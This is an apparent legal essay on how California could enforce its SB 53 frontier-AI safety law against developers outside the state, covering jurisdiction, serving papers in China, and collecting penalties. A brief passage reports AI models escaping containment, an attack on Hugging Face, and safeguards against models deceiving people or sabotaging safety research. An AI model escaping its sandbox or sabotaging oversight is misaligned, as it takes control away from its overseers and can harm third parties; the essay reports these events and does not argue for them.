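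Ten of the 11 judges on an enlarged Ninth Circuit panel agreed that California had jurisdiction. According to the court, Shopify knew that the phone was in California when it installed the software. The court overruled earlier decisions that had allowed a state jurisdiction over an online company only if the company treated that state differently from others. Under those decisions, a company could do business in all 50 states and be sued over it only in the one or two where it was at home.

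Two unpublished decisions, which don't bind later panels, show how the Ninth Circuit has applied the rule to foreign companies. In *John Doe 1 v. Fenix International Limited* (2026), two users alleged that the British company behind OnlyFans, a subscription site, had violated California's law on automatic renewals. The Ninth Circuit found that more than 10,000 Californian subscriptions and $400 million a year from Californian customers showed deliberate dealings with the state. It left the lower court to decide whether the claims related to those dealings and whether a suit in California was reasonable.

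The other decision, *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies* (2026), involved a company whose position was closer to that of a small foreign AI company. 3Commas, an Estonian firm, sold software for trading cryptocurrency, and customers sued over a data breach. Two of the three judges found jurisdiction. They relied on 3Commas's paid plans, the location data it collected for tax, and a privacy policy that mentioned California's rules and no other state's or country's. They also counted its contract with Cloudflare, a San Francisco internet company, under which disputes between the two firms would go to California courts. Judge Eric Miller dissented because the customers hadn't alleged that 3Commas knew they were in California. He added that the Cloudflare contract had nothing to do with the customers' claims.

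Miller was right about the contract. Almost every technology company buys something from Silicon Valley, and a supplier's standard terms are weak evidence of whether a customer does business with Californians. His other objection would matter less in a suit over SB 53, because a developer that charges by credit card has billing addresses and would have trouble denying that it knew where its customers lived.

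In *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?*, Goldman, a law professor, calls the Shopify opinion "absolutely unteachable" because he can't tell his students how Shopify could avoid jurisdiction in California. He also notes that the district court later dismissed Briskin's claims for lack of factual support, and asks whether California would still have jurisdiction if Shopify had broken no law. It would, because a court needs jurisdiction even to rule for a defendant. On 30 July 2026, the same judge let an amended complaint proceed, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify loses a second bid to dismiss a California class action* (2026).

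Goldman's question about avoiding jurisdiction is harder for a company that can't easily choose whom it serves. A developer selling access to a model can choose, by refusing Californian billing addresses and blocking connections from the state, but that wouldn't undo dealings that took place before the violation.

The ruling also has limits. DarrowEverett's *CIPA Litigation Persists For Online Businesses While Reform Bill Sits Idle* describes two later privacy suits, against a hotel company and a Georgia retailer, that federal judges in California dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. The law firm Wiley, in *Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025), called the decision an outlier among the courts. Most important for SB 53, a state court would follow the California Supreme Court rather than the Ninth Circuit.

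### Why sales to Americans in general aren't enough

A foreign developer might do a lot of business with the United States but very little with California. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Robert Nicastro couldn't sue an English manufacturer in New Jersey, where one of its metal-shearing machines had injured his hand. The manufacturer sold to the whole American market through an independent distributor and sent officials to trade shows in several states. But it had never advertised in New Jersey or sent anyone there, and no more than four of its machines had reached the state.

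Four of the six justices explained that a government's power over a defendant depends on the defendant's dealings with its territory. A foreign company could therefore in principle be subject to American courts without being subject to the courts of any one state. Justices Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito agreed only that the contacts with New Jersey were too slight. Breyer worried about what a broad rule would mean for a company that "targets the world by selling products from its Web site", as quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects Expansive Stream of Commerce Theory of Personal Jurisdiction*.

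Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff with a federal claim rely on a foreign company's dealings with the whole country if no single state's courts have power over it. The Attorney General can't use that rule to enforce SB 53, because SB 53 is a California statute. Moving the case to federal court wouldn't help either, because a federal court in California ordinarily has no more power over the defendant on a state-law claim than a state court there.

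In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits federal courts less than state courts in exercising power over outside defendants. If Congress passed its own version of SB 53, it could give federal courts power over a Chinese laboratory whose customers were spread thinly across the country, which California's legislature can't do for state courts.

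Nicastro's case would be a poor defense for a developer that sells subscriptions directly. The English company in that case had sold nothing to anyone in New Jersey and didn't control the distributor, whereas an AI developer with its own payment page sells to each Californian customer itself.

### When a subsidiary counts for its parent

Many foreign developers operate in California through local subsidiaries. The Attorney General can easily sue a local subsidiary, but SB 53 places its duties on the company that trained the model. If a parent in Paris trained the model and a subsidiary in Palo Alto only sells it, a judgment against the subsidiary would be against a company that does not owe those duties.

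SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million threshold, but it doesn't treat the companies as one for other purposes. A court would treat a parent and its subsidiary as one for jurisdiction only if the parent ignored their separation, for example by treating the subsidiary's bank account as its own, and if respecting that separation would cause an injustice. Neither ordinary ownership nor shared directors would be enough.

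The Attorney General can more easily establish jurisdiction over a parent that uses its subsidiary to reach Californian customers. In *Daimler*, the Supreme Court noted that a company can deal deliberately with a state by directing agents or distributors to act there, which may support specific jurisdiction. The Court rejected the separate argument that a subsidiary's importance to its parent makes the parent at home in California.

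To establish jurisdiction over an outside developer through its Californian subsidiary, the Attorney General must prove that the developer has the right to control the subsidiary. In *Williams v. Yamaha* (2017), boat owners sued Yamaha's Japanese parent in California over corroding outboard motors. Yamaha's American subsidiary had its headquarters in the state, but the Ninth Circuit found no jurisdiction over the parent because the owners hadn't shown that the parent had the right to control the subsidiary's actions. A developer that sets the prices and release date for its Californian subsidiary would be in a weaker position than Yamaha. If the developer also runs the servers that process Californian customers' requests, the Attorney General may be able to establish jurisdiction without relying on the subsidiary.

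### What eight developers have in California

The table sets out the main connections that the eight companies have made public.

| Developer | Offices and subsidiaries in California | Customers, apps and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Offices in Palo Alto; SpaceX, its parent, builds rockets in Hawthorne | Sells subscriptions to its Grok chatbot and access for programmers |
| Microsoft | Campus in Mountain View; subsidiaries GitHub in San Francisco and LinkedIn in Sunnyvale | Sells Copilot subscriptions and cloud services |
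| Amazon | AI laboratory in San Francisco, hardware laboratory in Sunnyvale, many warehouses | Sells access to its Nova models through its cloud business |
| Mistral | Office in Palo Alto | Sells chatbot subscriptions and access for programmers; releases open weights |
| Alibaba | Subsidiaries with offices and data centers in Silicon Valley | Sells cloud services and access to its Qwen models; offers a free chatbot; releases open weights |
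| ByteDance | Offices in San Jose and the Los Angeles area; has recruited AI researchers in San Jose | Offers consumer apps and sells advertising; its main chatbot, Doubao, serves China |
| DeepSeek | None publicly known | Offers a free app; sells access for programmers; releases open weights |
| Moonshot | None publicly known | Sells Kimi subscriptions and access for programmers; releases open weights |

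TikTok gives the Attorney General a weaker argument than it once did that California courts have power over ByteDance. Since January 2026, a joint venture in which ByteDance owns just under 20% has been responsible for TikTok's American user data and recommendation system. That minority stake wouldn't make the venture's dealings ByteDance's own, though ByteDance kept parts of the American business, including advertising.

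None of the eight appears to publish its number of paying customers in California, the figure a court would most want for Moonshot and DeepSeek. There is no fixed minimum. If Larkfield, the hypothetical Toronto developer, had 10,000 Californian subscribers paying $20 a month, it would earn $2.4 million a year there. That is far less than OnlyFans earns in the state, but probably still enough to give a California court power over Larkfield. In *Keeton v. Hustler* (1984), the Supreme Court let a New Hampshire court hear a libel suit against a magazine that sold less than 1% of its copies in the state, because it sold thousands there every month.

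### Offices and paid services

An office in California is the strongest connection a developer can have without being at home there, because opening one is a deliberate choice. Whether a claim over an unpublished safety framework relates to the office depends on what the staff do. If Amazon's researchers in San Francisco helped build the model, the connection is close. If ByteDance trained its new model in China, offered it only there, and used its Californian offices to sell advertising, the Attorney General's claim would have nothing to do with the company's large Californian workforce, and a court would probably dismiss it under *Bristol-Myers*.

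A paid service is a slightly weaker connection to California than an office, but it often makes a better case for jurisdiction because the claim is more likely to concern the service itself. In *Snowney v. Harrah's* (2005), a customer alleged that Nevada hotels, which advertised in California and took online bookings from Californians, had failed to disclose an energy surcharge. The California Supreme Court found jurisdiction even though the complaint was about an omission. Failing to publish a transparency report for a model on sale in California is much the same kind of omission.

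Jurisdiction is a little harder to establish when the violation is a failure to publish a framework. The developer could point out that SB 53, as written, requires a large developer to have a framework from the day it starts training, so the claim would be the same if it had no Californian customers. Ford made essentially that argument and lost, but in *Ford* the product had hurt people in the state, and an unpublished document may have hurt nobody. The Attorney General could establish jurisdiction more easily if a court adopted the narrower, local-conduct reading of SB 53, under which selling the model to Californians creates the duty.

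xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral would all have difficulty escaping a suit about a model they sell in California. Moonshot probably would too, despite having no known office in the state, if its Californian subscribers number in the thousands. Whether any of them owes the document in question depends on the statute's thresholds and reach.

A foreign developer could still argue that a suit in California would be unreasonable, and this argument sometimes works. In *Asahi Metal v. Superior Court* (1987), a Taiwanese tire company wanted a Japanese valve maker to share the cost of settling a suit over a motorcycle accident in California. The Supreme Court found it unreasonable to make the valve maker defend itself there when only the two foreign companies remained in the dispute. An SB 53 case would differ because the state itself would be suing to enforce a law meant to protect its residents.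 Judges also consider conflict with the defendant's own government, so a Chinese developer would have a better argument if Chinese law forbade it to release what California demanded.

### Free apps

A California court may have power over the developer of a free app even though the app earns nothing directly from its users. Briskin paid the retailer, not Shopify, and the Ninth Circuit focused on what Shopify gained from his data. A free chatbot can also collect valuable data, and its developer can usually infer a user's state from the internet connection. If DeepSeek offered a frontier model in its app to large numbers of Californians, a court following *Briskin* could well find that it had deliberately dealt with the state.

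State courts might be more cautious. DeepSeek could say that it made one app for the world and did nothing to seek Californian users. Its case would be strongest if the app had no advertising in the state, charged nothing and made little use of people's data. The Attorney General would look for evidence of the opposite, and would also point to DeepSeek's paid service for programmers. DeepSeek's contract with Apple, whose App Store terms choose Californian law, would strengthen the Attorney General's case somewhat under the majority's reasoning in *3Commas*, but very little under the dissent's.

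The claim is also harder to connect to the company's dealings with California than Briskin's was. Briskin sued over the tracking that connected Shopify to his phone. DeepSeek's failure to publish a framework would not intrude on its app's users in that way. The best argument for a connection is that the developer exposed Californians to a model without giving them safety information the law required. That argument works for the model in the app, but not for a more powerful one that DeepSeek was still testing in Hangzhou.

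### Open weights

The case for jurisdiction is weakest against a developer that uploads open weights to a site such as Hugging Face, headquartered in New York, and leaves a Californian host to run the model for paying customers. The host's many dealings with California are not the developer's, and under *Ford* a defendant's contacts with a state must be its own choice. In *Briskin*, the Ninth Circuit described an earlier case in which it required an online seller to have some control over where its products ended up. A developer gives up that control when it lets anyone download the weights.

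The California Supreme Court decided a similar case in *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002). Matthew Pavlovich, a student in Indiana, ran a website that posted code for defeating the copy protection on DVDs. An industry group sued him in California, arguing that he knew the code would harm the state's film and technology companies. The court held, four to three, that California had no jurisdiction. Pavlovich had posted information on a site that anyone could read, and knowing that it might cause harm in California was not enough to show that he had aimed it there.

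*Pavlovich* is an old case decided by a close vote, but a state judge would have to take it seriously. The Attorney General could argue that the case is different because Pavlovich himself was not running a business. A company may give away model weights to win customers for its paid service, and if some of those customers are in California, the free release and the paid sales look like parts of one commercial effort. Without sales in California, a court there might not have power over the developer even if someone used the weights in an attack on Sacramento.

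If the Attorney General could show that the developer deliberately dealt with California over the open model, the rest of the test for jurisdiction would be comparatively easy to meet. Releasing the weights triggers the transparency report requirement, so a claim over a missing report would relate closely to the release.

The license may create those dealings. When Moonshot released Kimi K2, it required any product that used the model and had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Because this condition applies to everyone, it is weak evidence of an interest in California. A negotiated contract with a Californian company would be much stronger evidence, particularly if Moonshot shared in the revenue or helped adapt the model. Cursor, the startup that used Kimi to help build its coding agent, is based in San Francisco. If Moonshot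 made a commercial agreement with Cursor for a future frontier model, it would struggle to argue that someone else had decided to bring that model to California.

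## How California could prove a violation and collect a penalty

California could probably collect an SB 53 penalty from a developer in Texas or Washington that keeps money or property in California. The Attorney General might win a judgment against a Chinese developer with no assets in the state and never collect it. In that case, an order that put the developer's Californian business at risk would be more useful than the penalty. As of early December 2026, the state appears not to have sought an SB 53 penalty from anyone.

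### How the state would learn of a violation

A missing safety framework is the easiest violation to notice, because large developers must publish theirs online. Anyone can also compare a published framework with what the company later does. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew reported that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon violated it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but a similar comparison today could start a case against a company in another state.

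Public documents reveal little about what happens inside a laboratory. SB 53 relies on developers to report this themselves, through a confidential channel described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If Cal OES receives nothing from a company, it can't tell whether the company had anything to report. Even the duty to summarize internal risks covers only "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that never assessed those risks could say it had nothing to send. It might still be violating its own framework, which must describe how it assesses them.

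SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, and the details came from the company itself and outside investigators, as Mission Local noted. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese laboratories had disclosed no escapes, but that didn't prove their models had never escaped.

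SB 53 also lets members of the public, including victims, report critical safety incidents. A Sacramento hospital could report an attack by a model even if the model's developer in Hangzhou had not. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of incident reports, but these will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers may not learn whether any developer outside California has reported.

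Whistleblowers could reveal much more, including how much computing power a training run used. An engineer who runs the training computers may not qualify for SB 53's protection, which covers only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law can still protect that engineer for reporting a violation. That law would do little for someone in Hangzhou, so the state is more likely to get reports from ByteDance's staff in San Jose.

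### The enforcement record so far

The public allegations under SB 53 are all against OpenAI and all come from a nonprofit called the Midas Project. In February 2026, it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't applied them.

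OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Rules that companies write for themselves can be hard to enforce because the Attorney General would have to prove what an unclear promise meant before proving that the company broke it.

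The Midas Project's second set of allegations, in September, would be easier to prove. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories that included loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI gave no tiers for three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to assessments under an older framework. The Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

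OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarize its framework assessments in each transparency report, so omitting those summaries could itself be a violation. The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. A court could count one violation for each of the three releases, for a maximum of $3 million, or one for each missing category, for twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million.

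The Attorney General's office has said little about these claims. In February it told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Around the same time, the office subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

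California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November under other laws, but some of the allegations would suit an SB 53 case. He accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

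California does not appear to have brought an enforcement action over frontier AI safety against any developer based outside the state. In the closest case, a private lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits sued five developers in November, naming two SpaceX companies among the defendants. The plaintiffs are asking for an injunction, not SB 53's penalty.

California generally has one year to sue for a statutory penalty unless the statute sets another period, and SB 53 doesn't set one. A penalty claim over GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore expire in February 2027, although the state might argue that the violation continued after the release or that the one-year period began later. Unfair competition claims have a four-year limit, which is one reason for the Attorney General to prefer them.

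### A case against a company in Texas or Washington

Suppose a large developer in Austin sells a frontier model to Californians without publishing a transparency report. Before suing, the Attorney General can investigate under a general state law that lets department heads issue subpoenas. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court accepted that such an investigation may begin on mere suspicion, or because officials want assurance that nobody is breaking the law.

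A subpoena doesn't guarantee quick answers, as the state's complaints about OpenAI's responses show. If the Austin company had no office in California, the state might also need a Texas court's help to enforce the subpoena. Once the state sued, though, the company would be a party to the case and would have to produce relevant documents wherever it kept them.

Those documents would probably settle whether the model exceeded 10^26 operations, because training logs record which chips ran, for how long and how efficiently. The company might object that the logs are trade secrets. xAI called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" in its suit over AB 2013, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A judge can address that objection by restricting who sees the logs. The state would have to prove only that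 a violation was more likely than not, the usual standard for civil penalties in California.

Delivering the lawsuit is simple within the United States. California lets a plaintiff serve a defendant in another state by first-class mail with a return receipt. Microsoft and Amazon also have registered agents in California to accept legal papers.

Collection is simple too if the company has assets in California. The state can have a sheriff take money from a bank account, put a lien on a building, or claim payments that customers owe the company. It can't take an affiliate's property merely because SB 53 counts the affiliate's revenue. If xAI owed the penalty, for example, the state would first seek xAI's own accounts and offices, not a rocket factory owned by its parent.

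### The penal judgment rule

California would find it harder to collect a penalty from a Texas company with no assets there. States must normally honor each other's court judgments, but the *penal judgment rule* makes an exception for judgments that impose punishment.

The leading case is *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). Collis Huntington had lent money to a New York company. One of its directors, Henry Attrill, had signed a false statement that investors had paid for their shares in full, and New York law made him personally liable for the company's debts. Huntington won about $100,000 in New York and tried to collect in Maryland, whose highest court refused because it considered the liability a penalty. The US Supreme Court disagreed. The test was whether the law's purpose was to punish an offense against the public or to compensate someone injured by the wrong. The New York law compensated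 Huntington as an unpaid creditor, so Maryland had to honor the judgment.

SB 53's penalty punishes a violation rather than compensating a victim. Only the Attorney General can recover it, its size depends on the severity of the violation, and no injured person has a right to any of the money. In an even closer case, *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), the Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect a judgment it had won against a Louisiana insurer for failing to file reports with Wisconsin's insurance commissioner. A developer that failed to send reports to California's Office of Emergency Services would be in much the same position as the insurer.

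Courts still apply the rule. In *City of Oakland v. Desert Outdoor Advertising* (2011), Oakland had won a California judgment against a company for putting up a billboard that violated city rules, and it tried to collect in Nevada. The Nevada Supreme Court applied *Huntington*, found that the judgment punished an offense against the public, and declined to enforce it.

California could argue that modern civil penalties are a routine tool of regulation rather than punishment. The Supreme Court also narrowed the old exceptions somewhat in *Milwaukee County v. M.E. White* (1935), which required states to honor each other's tax judgments. But *Oakland* suggests that California would have trouble winning with this argument in at least one neighboring state. The rule allows courts to refuse but doesn't require them to, so a court in Washington might help California even if a court in Texas would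 not.

This rule hardly matters for the developers most likely to owe a penalty. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all have offices in California, so the state shouldn't need a court elsewhere to collect. The rule protects companies that earn money from Californians but keep none of it in the state.

Larkfield, the hypothetical Toronto developer, is such a company. Attrill had moved to Ontario, where Huntington also sued him, and in 1893 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for Canadian cases, distinguished punishment from compensation in the same way. In *United States v. Ivey* (1996), Ontario's Court of Appeal enforced American judgments for the cost of cleaning up pollution because they reimbursed the government. An Ontario court would probably refuse to collect SB 53's penalty from Larkfield. California would have a much better chance of collecting any refunds it had also won for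 customers whom Larkfield misled.

### Proving that a Chinese model exceeded the threshold

If the developer is in Hangzhou, California would first have to show that the company trained a frontier model, perhaps without seeing its training logs. If the company published the model's active parameters and training tokens, an expert could testify to roughly how many operations the training took, using the standard formula. The case would be strong if the estimate were 3 × 10^26 operations, but weak at 1.1 × 10^26 unless other evidence supported it.

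Without those figures, an expert might have to infer compute from benchmark scores, using a method that Epoch AI found was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Suppose this method gave an estimate of 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold, and its errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the true figure exceeded 10^26 would then be roughly three in four. In principle, that would meet the state's burden of proof, which is more likely than not, though a judge would still want corroboration.

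Some corroboration may be available in California. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is based in Santa Clara, and the Attorney General could subpoena its sales records. These would show who bought chips, though not necessarily who rented them or which model they trained. Prospectuses, research papers, executives' claims about the size of a training run, and former engineers could also help.

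The company's refusal to cooperate might help California most. If the company defies an order to produce its training records, a California judge can impose sanctions, including treating the disputed fact as proved. If it ignores the suit, it can lose by default, and the court then generally accepts the state's well-pleaded allegations about its conduct. The Attorney General might therefore win without proving the compute figure at trial, but only after properly serving the company with the lawsuit.

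### Delivering the lawsuit in China

China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention of 1965, a treaty on sending legal papers abroad. It lets plaintiffs mail the papers unless the receiving country objects, and China has objected. So California would have to send a request, with a Chinese translation, to China's Ministry of Justice, which would arrange delivery. This often takes many months.

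The ministry could refuse if it decided that delivery would infringe China's sovereignty or security. It could also object that the treaty covers only "civil or commercial" matters, a phrase the treaty doesn't define. American lawyers tend to include any case that isn't criminal, while some countries exclude suits in which a government uses its public powers. A suit that only a state's chief law officer can bring, for a penalty payable to the state, could well be excluded.

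If the treaty did not cover the suit, California's courts could replace the treaty's procedure with another method of service likely to give the company actual notice. China would probably regard service by that method as an intrusion, because its civil procedure law forbids foreign authorities to serve documents on its territory without permission. A Chinese court would then be even less likely to respect the judgment.

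Even if the ministry never responds, a court may eventually enter a default judgment. The treaty allows this when the plaintiff used an approved method of service, at least six months have passed, and reasonable efforts have produced no certificate of delivery. China has expressly accepted that rule.

California may be able to avoid the treaty entirely if a foreign developer has a subsidiary in the United States. In *Volkswagen v. Schlunk* (1988), a man whose parents had died in a car crash sued the German carmaker in Illinois and delivered the court papers to its American subsidiary. Illinois law treated the subsidiary as the carmaker's agent for receiving them, even though the carmaker had never appointed it. The US Supreme Court held that the treaty didn't apply, because delivery was complete without sending anything abroad.

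A California appeals court took a similar approach in *Yamaha v. Superior Court* (2009), which allowed a plaintiff to serve Yamaha's Japanese parent through its California subsidiary. But serving the parent properly doesn't give a court power over it, as the later boat motor case against Yamaha showed.

The Attorney General could try this method on Alibaba and ByteDance, but not on DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no known subsidiary in California. The European Union's AI Act addresses this problem by generally requiring developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before offering general-purpose models there. SB 53 doesn't require outside developers to name an agent in Sacramento, but California's legislature could add that requirement.

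### Evidence that Chinese law keeps in China

A Chinese developer defending itself could face conflicting orders. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law (2021) bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. In serious cases, the company can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and lose its business license.

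American courts don't automatically excuse a company in that position. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American judges could still order a party to produce documents despite a French law of this type. Judges must weigh how important the documents are, whether there is another way to get them, and each country's interests. The Ninth Circuit weighed these factors in *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992) and upheld fines of $10,000 a day against a Beijing company that had cited Chinese secrecy law in refusing to disclose its finances.

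California would have a good argument for a court order requiring the company to produce the training records, since they are central to the case and hard to replace. The company's best response would be to apply to Beijing for approval and show the judge that it had tried. Article 36 wouldn't protect copies stored in San Jose or Singapore.

The same article could affect ordinary compliance with SB 53. China uses the term "law enforcement" broadly enough to include many administrative agencies, so the article might cover California's Office of Emergency Services even though it isn't a court. A cautious company might seek permission before sending the office its confidential risk summaries, even if no one had sued it. Publishing a transparency report for anyone to read is less likely to raise this problem.

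Newer Chinese rules cover more than evidence. Regulations issued in March 2025 under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allow countermeasures against foreigners who use lawsuits to harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that let the government forbid people to carry out foreign measures it has identified as "improper" exercises of jurisdiction. There is no public sign that Beijing has applied either set of regulations to SB 53. If it did, Alibaba could be punished in China for paying a California penalty.

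### Collecting from a company in China

Chinese courts sometimes enforce California judgments. In 2017, a court in Wuhan enforced a Los Angeles judgment that ordered a couple to repay about $147,000 over a sale of company shares. The court did so partly because a federal court in California had enforced a Chinese judgment against an American helicopter maker.

No treaty obliges China to enforce a penalty owed to a US state government, and Chinese courts may reject any foreign judgment that violates China's sovereignty or public interest. Under 2021 guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, judges should not enforce the part of a foreign damages award that exceeds the actual loss. An SB 53 penalty does not compensate for any loss, so a Chinese court would almost certainly refuse to enforce it.

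Missouri has tried to collect a much larger sum from China. In 2020 it sued the Chinese government and other Chinese bodies over the COVID-19 pandemic. Chinese authorities refused to deliver the papers Missouri sent through the Hague system, citing sovereignty and security, so the state had to serve them by other methods. No defendant appeared in court. In March 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment of about $24 billion on the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment.

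Missouri's attorney general promised to seize Chinese assets, including farmland. Late that year, Missouri was still asking the US State Department to deliver formal notice of the judgment to the Chinese government. In December, Chinese institutions including Wuhan's city government sued Missouri in Wuhan for about $50 billion. There is no public sign that Missouri has collected anything.

California would have some advantages over Missouri. A private company like Alibaba lacks the special legal protection that foreign governments have for their property in the United States. It would also be easier to identify a company's assets than to show that a piece of farmland belonged to the Chinese state. But Missouri's judgment was for damages and came from a federal court, so the penal judgment rule would be less of an obstacle to enforcing it in other states.

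An uncollected judgment could still be a nuisance to a growing company. A California money judgment generally lasts ten years, is renewable and accrues 10% simple interest a year. After five years, Moonshot would owe $1.5 million on a $1 million penalty, and the state could try to collect from any office or bank account the company opened in California. Moonshot could try to have the judgment set aside, but it would have to hire lawyers and argue about jurisdiction in the court where it had failed to appear.

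### App-store revenue and other assets in California

A company with no office in California may still have money there. Apple and Google, both based in the state, collect subscription payments for many app developers and pass on the proceeds. After winning a judgment, the Attorney General could ask a court to order the two companies to pay the state what they owe the developer. Their obligation would come from that debt, since SB 53 itself imposes no duty on app stores.

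If Larkfield's 10,000 Californian subscribers each paid $20 a month through Apple and Apple kept 30%, Larkfield's share would be $140,000 a month, enough to pay a $1 million judgment in a little over seven months. Sales outside California could shorten that time if the same Apple company owed Larkfield the proceeds. Collecting from Apple wouldn't work against a free app like DeepSeek's, and a company could avoid it by moving its customers to a payment service abroad.

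A subsidiary is a less certain source of money. The state could claim the parent's shares in a California subsidiary, or any debt the subsidiary owed its parent. It couldn't simply take money from the subsidiary's bank account, because a subsidiary doesn't ordinarily owe its parent's penalties.

### An injunction under the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions, which SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for. The Attorney General could argue that selling a model without the report SB 53 requires is an unlawful business practice, and ask a judge to forbid sales to Californians until the company publishes one. If the company disobeyed, the court could fine it for contempt, although those fines would be as hard to collect in China as the original penalty.

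California already sues out-of-state defendants for injunctions and civil penalties. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asked a San Francisco court for both against two Florida companies and several individuals over computer files for making guns with 3D printers. Like a developer of open weights, these defendants distribute files that anyone can copy. An order might stop the original publisher from offering the files, but it wouldn't remove copies that other people had already downloaded.

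A developer could also owe more under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. The limit is $2,500 per violation, but courts may count each misleading communication separately. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If Larkfield sent a false safety claim to all 10,000 of its Californian subscribers, the maximum penalty could be $25 million. A missing report is harder to count as many violations, because the company hasn't sent anyone a misleading communication.

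### Purchasing rules, app stores and cloud hosts

State agencies could refuse to buy AI services from any developer that doesn't comply with SB 53. The dormant commerce clause largely leaves a state free to choose its suppliers when it spends its own money. A rule aimed only at Chinese companies would be riskier, because the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma. A rule covering all developers would have little effect on DeepSeek and would mainly affect Microsoft and Amazon, which sell a great deal to governments and are already within California's reach.

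The Attorney General has sometimes used powers outside SB 53. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, he negotiated commitments that it would prioritize safety and stay in California, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He had leverage because OpenAI held charitable assets, which his office protects, but he has no comparable leverage over Alibaba or xAI.

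App stores are the more promising route to foreign developers, and South Korea has shown that it can work. In February 2025, after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there. DeepSeek wanted Korean users, so it revised its privacy policy without the regulator having to collect a penalty, and downloads resumed in late April.

California could ask Apple and Google to cooperate, but would have trouble forcing them. One obstacle is section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content others provide. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment against a former client over defamatory reviews, along with an order requiring the review site Yelp to remove them. The California Supreme Court held that section 230 protected Yelp, which hadn't been a defendant, from the order. App stores would make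 a similar argument, though it is less clear that the statute protects them when they process payments for an unlawful sale.

Montana targeted app stores directly in 2023, with a law that threatened them with fines of $10,000 a day for offering TikTok. A federal judge blocked it before it took effect, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment and the commerce clause and intruded on foreign affairs. An order to withhold one model until its developer publishes a safety report would be much narrower than a ban on a social network. But California would still do better to obtain an order against the developer first and then ask the stores to respect it.

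Cloud hosts that run open-weight models are harder for California to reach. An injunction against a developer can also bind people who knowingly help the developer break it, but a San Francisco company that downloaded a Hangzhou developer's model before the lawsuit and now runs it for its own customers can argue that it is acting for itself.

### A $1 million penalty against the value of California

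The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can owe it, and a much smaller share for most of the developers outside California that might owe it.

| Developer's group | Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company just over the threshold | $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
| SpaceX, xAI's parent | $15 billion | 0.007% | 35 minutes |
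| Alibaba | $137 billion | 0.0007% | Less than 4 minutes |
| Microsoft | $282 billion | 0.0004% | Less than 2 minutes |

Even ten maximum penalties would equal only 2% of the smallest covered company's annual revenue. The state and the company could each easily spend more on legal fees than the amount of the penalty.

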